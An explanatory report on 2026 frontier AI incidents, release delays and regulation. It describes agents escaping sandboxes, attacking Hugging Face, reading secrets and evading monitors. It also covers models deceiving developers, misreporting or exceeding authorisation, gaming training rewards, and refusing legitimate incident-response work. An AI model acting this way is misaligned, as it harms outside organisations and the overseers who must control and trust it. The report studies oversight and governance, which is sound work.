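In early July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, and gave each one a piece of software with a known flaw that it had to exploit to retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages, and later to get onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and data.

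The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. Many had already used a shortcut to work out the hidden code, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. They sought data on Hugging Face that might help them get around this check. OpenAI's version of the software did not include this check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Babcock and colleagues described a similar case in 2017, in which a hypothetical system attacks its host computer to get a higher score in a video game. In the real case, many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably wrong, and most of those agents took part anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in and a few refused.

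The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered systems belonging to customers of other companies. Inside OpenAI, they gained control of part of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Axios also reports that Alabama's attorney general is investigating and other states have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

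#### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents with forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after an outage, then rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests |
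| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. People had failed to share information, and better software would have fixed only part of that problem.

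OpenAI later tested how much difference its usual safeguards would have made. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that its current monitors, which it had improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR did not check either result.

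The agents in this incident were confined for research and were not doing real work for the company. To make them more useful, OpenAI had given them one connection to the outside, a service for installing software packages, and they used it to get out. Lampson warned in 1973 that a confined program could leak information through any service it shares with others.

One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale the same week. Customers' copies ran with safeguards that the test copies lacked. The model was more dangerous in the laboratory than on the market at the time, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because few customers ask a model to spend enormous effort on an impossible hacking task.

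#### How good the evidence is

METR's investigators, who included a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could study and agreed with them on seven questions. The investigators did not examine the safeguards, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

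The records of more than a thousand agents were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, which they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, all in minor tests of the method as far as METR could tell. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to give them more complete data, which a company trying to hide the main facts would probably not have done.

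OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. In June, staff let the evaluation continue, but they must now pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

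### Tens of thousands of incidents

More cases came out in September. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covered further findings by outside researchers. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company then disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

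On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources said models had escaped from test environments, got around safeguards, or tried to avoid monitors. The total included failed attempts, and tests in which companies deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

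The companies run at least hundreds of thousands of tests, so a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a large total. If 2% of 500,000 tests go wrong, there are 10,000 incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, all designed so that the model could complete the task only by escaping. A total that combines such results with a real break-in is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are.

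The number of incidents matters for supervision. If an investigator needed one hour for each of 30,000 incidents, the work would take about 17 years for one person, or two months for a team of 100. Companies will have to let AI tools sort most of the cases. Chan called the tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". A company could therefore overlook a serious incident among thousands of trivial ones, as OpenAI did in June when it had far fewer alerts.

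Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off caused by an unusual test of an unreleased model, and they expect better controls to make later incidents milder. Other executives and researchers in the industry doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, because they would have to anticipate every method a persistent model might try. Both groups could be right, since simple fixes can block the known methods without blocking unknown ones. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, for the second time in three months.

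Similar problems have occurred outside the companies. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet by agents based on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute that began in late July. The danger comes from running capable agents with internet access and few safeguards, whichever organisation runs them.

### What the law requires

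Three sets of rules now cover internal use. Two are state laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in California and the RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, in New York. The third is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three require leading developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use. Developers must also report on those risks, describing their safeguards and any remaining danger.

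Maheshwari and colleagues have written a common format that would satisfy all three. They recommend that a company write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and include an argument for why the model is safe to deploy. Details about the threat from employees would go to regulators in confidence.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies disclose each model's capabilities, how they use it, their safeguards, and who is responsible for decisions. Some disclosures are risky, since a precise description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or an AI agent avoid it. Part of the reporting under these rules is therefore private, so the public may learn less than regulators do.

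These rules require companies to plan and report, but let them decide whether to deploy. A report can also be no more reliable than the tests behind it. If Anthropic had written one on 24 February, it would have relied on a review that missed Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour. Later reports could have corrected it, which is an argument for METR's preference for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of single models at release.

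A rule that takes effect when a company starts using a model for real work could miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because those agents were only being tested. To cover such incidents, regulators would have to treat large evaluations as internal use, or require monitoring from the start of training, as METR recommended in 2025.

### Which dangers are greater inside

The danger of misuse is greater outside the laboratory, mainly because there are many more users. If one person in 10,000 would use a model to do serious harm, a company with 5,000 employees would have 0.5 such people on average, while a service with 100 million users would have 10,000. Even if safeguards stopped 99% of those users, 100 would not be stopped, which is 200 times as many as inside the company.

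An employee can do more damage than a typical customer, because internal versions of a model may refuse no requests and have access to far more computing power. An executive who secretly used the best model to gain political or economic power would be especially hard to stop. But the company knows who its employees are, and can vet them and record what they do. It loses this advantage if it is careless about whom it treats as an insider, as the case of the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission shows.

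A hosted release makes a model easier to steal because it adds copies of the weights. But the research cluster and the people who work there are targets either way, so keeping the model internal removes only the added risk. If the chance of theft were 3% a year for a released model and 2% for an internal one, keeping it internal would avoid a third of the risk. The internal model may also be worth more to a thief, because nobody can get anything comparable by paying for it.

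Heavy internal use narrows the difference further. The OpenAI agents were looking for clues about a test score, but they gained administrator access and read hundreds of secrets on the way. A human intruder with the same access could have searched for something more valuable. If a company's agents can get that far, foreign intelligence services may be able to as well.

At least in 2026, harmful action by the model itself was a greater danger inside the laboratory than in public use. The newest models had the fewest safeguards and the widest permissions there, and they worked on code, training data and monitoring systems that affect every later model. Public use could still produce more incidents in total. If safeguards make a model 100 times less likely to fail on each task, but customers give it 1,000 times as many tasks as the laboratory does, public use will produce ten times as many failures.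 Most of those failures would damage one customer's files or accounts, whereas a hidden flaw in the next model's training could affect all of its users.

This difference depends on choices that companies can change fairly quickly. If OpenAI keeps its new monitoring in place and finishes the more isolated test environments it is building, its next unreleased model should be better guarded than the one that attacked Hugging Face, although that model will probably also be better at finding ways out.

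## Releases that were delayed, limited or cancelled

A company that guards an unreleased model well can take more time before releasing it, but it has to be willing to do so. Commercial pressure does not always lead developers to release a model as soon as it is finished. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 it delayed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The companies made these four decisions themselves, whereas the US government imposed the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

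### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. At the time, it published the weights of only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full version because of concerns over "malicious applications", according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter mtslive. People might have used the model to mass-produce fake news or spam, for example.

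OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

OpenAI gave up little by waiting because it did not yet sell access to its models, though some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. No safety framework required the delay, since OpenAI first published one in December 2023. If the danger had been real, the delay would have achieved less than planned, because in August 2019 two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

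### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. It later extended access from about 40 organisations to several hundred that work on infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

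Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it instead released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of at least similar ability, and let Glasswing partners move to the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had made wider access conditional on first developing safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic justified the release with test results. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and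 costly enough that it could catch people before they used one on a large scale.

Anthropic's hurry to release Fable is easier to see in the model's filters than in its release date. Anthropic wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Fable therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Most customers lost nothing, because the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists lost much of what was new about the model.

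Limiting access to Mythos Preview also cost Anthropic less revenue than it might seem. Its list price was more than twice Fable's, and customers without access could still buy Opus. Computing power may also have been scarce, since Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. If so, Anthropic couldn't have served everyone who wanted Mythos Preview, and it lost less by limiting access.

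### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra under its safety framework, which requires extra safeguards for a model with Critical hacking ability. A model has this ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra went on sale on 3 September.

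The public therefore waited 27 days after the first warning. The full delay was probably longer, because the Hugging Face break-in had already held up Astra's training. A spokesperson put the delay at "a certain number of weeks", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Even after the release, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use Astra for advanced hacking work. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

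#### The safeguards OpenAI added

In the weeks before the release, OpenAI strengthened its protection against theft, misuse and harmful action by the model:

- **Theft:** It encrypted saved versions of the model and isolated the environments in which it trained and tested them.
- **Misuse:** It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and extended its monitoring of those accounts.
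- **Harmful action:** It trained Astra to stay within its instructions. It also added monitors that check the reasoning and actions of customers' agents whenever they use tools, and can stop them.

OpenAI tested the models' refusals with jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but people can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

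1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

For Sol, it would be over 99%. Refusals alone won't stop a persistent attacker, so OpenAI also has to filter requests and watch for suspicious accounts.

In a simulation with tempting targets nearby, the company also gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

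However, OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers pushed it to. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) cites simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it said were real. The institute published these results 25 days after Astra went on sale.

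#### What the delay cost

OpenAI counts on sales to people who defend computer systems, but it restricted the features they most wanted. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work on repairing flaws. False alarms could also interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to a break-in, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

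OpenAI also held back while its main rival, Anthropic, did not. In mid-August Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI was under pressure from its staff as well as its competitors. Its head of safety systems and several other leaders of its safety work had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

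### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice in three months. Pausing training can set a company back more than delaying a release, because it also delays later models.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to mtslive, OpenAI had never done this before in its ten-year history. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and sometimes it learns to cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of their models' bad behaviour to the environments used for this training.

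OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued. An internal model that soon resolved more than 100 open mathematical problems began training that same day, which suggests that even a few weeks' pause can delay substantial research progress.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that this came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

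OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause. The exercise also revealed that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it judged for itself when it had met that condition. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

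### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

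Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user may never learn of an action they did not authorise.

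The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but noted that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI's loss was limited. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and the company kept the most expensive part of the work on GPT-6.1, the base model, which it planned to use for later versions.

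GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so OpenAI seems to have made progress on the first of GPT-6.1's faults. Progress on the second is more doubtful, because in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced these omissions.

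The good scores may also be less reliable than before. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. After the cancellation, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, had warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause.

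### Why the companies held back

| Model | What the company withheld | For how long | Under which rule | Main cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The full weights, from almost everyone | Almost nine months | None | Criticism from researchers | No strong evidence that people had misused smaller versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model, from everyone except selected organisations | For good, but Fable 5 followed after nine weeks | Anthropic's condition that strong safeguards come first | Public sales | Filters that Anthropic considered strong enough |
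| GPT-6 Astra | The model, from the public, and later its advanced hacking features | At least 27 days, and longer for the hacking features | OpenAI's safety framework | Sales, research time and computing power | OpenAI's judgement that the new safeguards were sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model, from all customers | For good, but GPT-6.2 followed in November | OpenAI's own standard for alignment | A planned launch and some customers' loyalty | Nothing, though GPT-6.2 took its place |

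These cases show that companies do not always release a model as soon as they can. But in every case the public got a model of similar or probably greater ability within nine months, so the companies' restraint affected when people got the new abilities, and with which safeguards, more than whether they got them.

A large lead makes it easier to delay a release, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking ability of any model, so Anthropic probably had such a lead. But OpenAI delayed Astra while Anthropic was selling Fable, so a company can wait a few weeks without a large lead.

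The danger of Mythos Preview and Astra was easy to demonstrate, because a working attack on a real browser is hard to dispute. GPT-2's danger was mostly a prediction. GPT-6.1's faults appeared only in test scores, but OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that exceeded their instructions, and would have had trouble explaining why it released a model that was worse in that respect.

In all four cases people had a substitute, such as a smaller GPT-2 or last month's Astra, so they lost little by waiting. But that can't explain much by itself about why these releases were held back, since developers nearly always have an older model available and usually release the new one anyway.

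No law required any of these decisions. Astra's delay is the best evidence that a company's own rule can affect a release, because OpenAI wrote the rule before it had Astra. But the rule was not strictly binding, because OpenAI itself decided what it meant, whether it applied to Astra and when the safeguards were good enough.

None of the 2026 delays lasted long enough to threaten the company's survival, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer would hold back a model for a year while a rival sold something better.

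### Who should decide

Jackson praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 but thought it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. He pointed to the financial reward for having the best model on the market, and to OpenAI's record. Its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and the company apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that some of the agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI kept behaving sensibly, companies further behind would have more reason to take risks.

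Jackson was asking who should have the right to approve a model. One reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. That is a fair defence of a company's right to withhold a model, but it doesn't answer Jackson's question, because a government could require its own approval and still let the company withhold the model.

Companies do have advantages in judging their own models. They know the models best, can test them from the start of training and can act within a day. Outsiders often get involved late, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people debated the cancellation, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. But carmakers also have to satisfy regulators, and other companies can't easily hide a failed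 brake test.

Outside auditors could check a company's evidence before a release. Barez called for independent oversight and wanted to know how OpenAI had reached its decision, though he warned that companies might turn the process to their own benefit. In outside reviews, METR and Redwood Research found serious weaknesses that OpenAI needed to repair, but both organizations depended on the company for access and could not make it wait until they had checked the repairs.

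Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought slowing down was irrelevant. Unlike auditors, governments can compel a reluctant company, but they need clear standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the US framework for voluntary reviews did not define what level of national risk was unacceptable or which models counted as state of the art. Governments also have their own reasons to hurry. Condon quotes President Trump as saying, days before the cancellation, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

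Requiring two approvals reduces the chance that a dangerous model gets through, at some cost. Suppose a company and a regulator each catch 80% of unsafe models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve a release, the share of unsafe models that get through falls from 20% to

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If a company and a regulator must both approve a release, and each independently blocks 10% of safe models, the share of safe models blocked rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. If the regulator relies on the company's own test results, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second approval will add much less than an independent one would.

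### A proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies jointly set a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

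An agreement like this would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, but it works only if everyone can tell when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or part of a word, gives a probability for every possible continuation. If the *N* pieces that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

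(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a minimum, and companies would need adequate safeguards to go below it.

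Perplexity gives a single number for any language model, and it tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more data. A perplexity threshold would make it harder to dispute whether a model had crossed the line. Anthropic found this difficult to judge with its own thresholds. The companies would still have to agree on the test text, keep it out of their training data and split it into tokens in the same way.

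Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company could train a model to predict the chosen text badly without making it worse at anything else.

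Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because both companies have linked reinforcement learning to their models' cheating.

The companies could base the limits on tests of dangerous abilities instead, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra. These tests measure the danger more directly but go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, and OpenAI then had to build another from newer security flaws because the model might already have seen the answers.

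## The case for releasing early

If a company delays a dangerous model, a less careful rival may deploy one first. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called this the "deployment problem". A developer close to building an extremely powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by using it too soon, but if the developer waits too long, a less cautious one could cause the same catastrophe. Karnofsky compared the competitors to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all of them.

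Karnofsky divided developers into cautious and incautious ones. The cautious ones have to stay strong enough to stop the others from deploying dangerous systems, but not hurry so much that they cause a disaster themselves. He therefore wanted them to deploy a powerful system urgently once they were confident it was safe. The system could repair security flaws, help with safety research and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. A dangerous AI would also find it harder to make money or gain allies in a world that already had many safe ones.

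Developers may struggle to know when to be confident that a system is safe. Karnofsky warned that training might teach an AI to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, so making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it reliably safe. Companies are also likely to consider themselves cautious. Most of the defensive work on his list doesn't require a public release, since a company can use an AI to repair software without selling access to everyone. The deployment problem is therefore a better argument for using a powerful model early than for releasing it to the public.

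### Why delaying release alone could backfire

In late June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more direct argument for public release, *Beware delaying public deployment*. At the time, Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview from the public, and the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The author feared that these well-meant delays were doing harm by widening the gap between internal and public AI systems.

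The first premise is that a model which can do AI research without human help will largely determine the goals of its successors. If it has unintended goals or a secret loyalty to a few people, the next model will probably inherit them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same group, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds a superintelligent successor with harmful goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to this successor, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills humanity. A safety test just before the final release would come years too late.

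This premise applies fully only when AI research no longer needs people. In early 2026, METR found that companies' internal agents were still weak at strategic judgement, so human researchers had chances to notice a flaw. But Anthropic was using Mythos Preview to help train other models, in some cases with little human involvement, so a weaker form of the premise already applied.

The second premise is that delaying a release does not slow this research. Employees keep using the model, and the company can run experiments on chips that would have served customers. This describes Mythos Preview well but GPT-6 Astra less well, because OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A long delay also costs the company revenue that could have paid for research.

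The third premise is that a wide gap is harmful in itself. Most people, including most officials, judge AI by the models they can use, so they prepare for weaker systems than the ones that exist. The few people who control the best model also gain power over everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made both points in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The gap grows as research speeds up, even if the delay stays the same. If AI tripled the pace of research, a three-month delay would leave the public as far behind as a nine-month delay would have before.

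Companies could inform the public without releasing the model. In 2025, METR wanted developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for managing them, with much stronger protection for whistleblowers. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a similar proposal in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, calling for independent audits and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

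The June essay argues that giving access only to selected outsiders misses most of the benefits, because it takes wide use to reveal a model's true abilities and make society aware of them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gave a similar reason in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said people can read an essay about what AI will do and find it interesting, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable".

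How much an earlier release would help depends on how quickly people can act on what they see. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, AI affects society only when people turn it into applications and adopt them, and each stage can only happen so fast. If that is right, two extra months with a model will do little to prepare a hospital or a school system, though they might be enough for a legislature to notice a danger.

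The last premise is that nobody can count on stopping a dangerous successor at the point of release. A sufficiently capable AI might pretend to be safe during testing, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. It would also be so useful that companies and governments would press for its release, much as the petitioners do in Feynman's story. Even if people did hold it back, it might escape, or somebody might steal and deploy it.

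The author tentatively concludes from these premises that a company shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal deployment. For models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research, the author thinks companies should release them publicly before using them for that research.

This would reverse the usual order of deployment and give up some of its benefits. Employees discovered the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview before it could harm customers. The author accepts that internal use helps a company judge a model, but would prefer it to begin with work where mistakes matter less. For example, employees could use a new model to write ordinary business software for a month before using it on the code that trains its successor.

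The author also suspects that some safety laws widen the gap. Legal liability, for instance, might make companies delay releases without affecting internal use. This assumes that internal use does no direct harm, which the break-in at Hugging Face soon called into question. The author lists California's SB 53 as another example because it requires a risk assessment before a public release, but that law covers internal use too.

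### Misuse, rivals and harm that lasts

A public release also gives criminals and hostile states access to the model. The author's answer to this objection depends on how dangerous the model is. For a model at the level of Mythos, the author considers the risk of a global catastrophe from misuse quite low, and would have released Mythos soon after training.

The author concedes that delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling such a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term. Over the next one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare. Further ahead, the worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent systems invent. How well society had handled AI as a whole would then matter more than any particular defence.

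Suppose a three-month delay makes an AI takeover 0.2 percentage points more likely, because fewer outsiders notice that something has gone wrong. The delay would be the greater danger if an immediate release carried a 0.05% chance of an equally bad catastrophe through misuse, but not if it carried a 1% chance. Nobody can estimate either figure that precisely, so people who accept every premise can still disagree about whether to delay a particular model. The author was also writing before OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating for hacking, and a judgement about Mythos doesn't settle what to do with a more dangerous model.

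The author thinks biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusals can prevent them with less harm to defenders. Refusing cyber requests does more harm because someone repairing software often needs the same help from the model as an attacker.

The author thinks that speeding up rivals is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early. Competitors can distil a public model or use it in their own research, which brings dangerous systems closer and leaves the leader less time for precautions. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this harm, and suggests safeguards that stop customers from using a model for advanced AI research. Anthropic has begun trying to do this.

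Such safeguards will probably miss some cases, because much AI research consists of ordinary programming and statistics, and distillation can work with very few of a model's answers. The author's reply is therefore weaker here than on misuse, especially if the leading company is more careful than its rivals. If the rivals are equally careful, a smaller lead does less harm and leaves power less concentrated.

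A company that waits can still release a model later, and it could not undo any harm from releasing it now, so it has good reason to wait when a short delay would answer an important question about the model. But waiting can also do permanent harm if the company keeps using the model to build its successors. This argument clearly favours waiting only if the company leaves the model idle until release, or at least keeps it away from AI research.

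### Learning from small failures

Developers had an older argument for early release that doesn't depend on what they do internally. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it once expected a sudden moment when AI became powerful enough to change the world, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is gradual, people can learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and society has time to adapt.

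OpenAI gave its staged release of GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company who had worked on that release, disagreed. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, exactly as the company now recommends. Both accounts fit the facts, because a staged release puts out the smallest model early and delays the largest.

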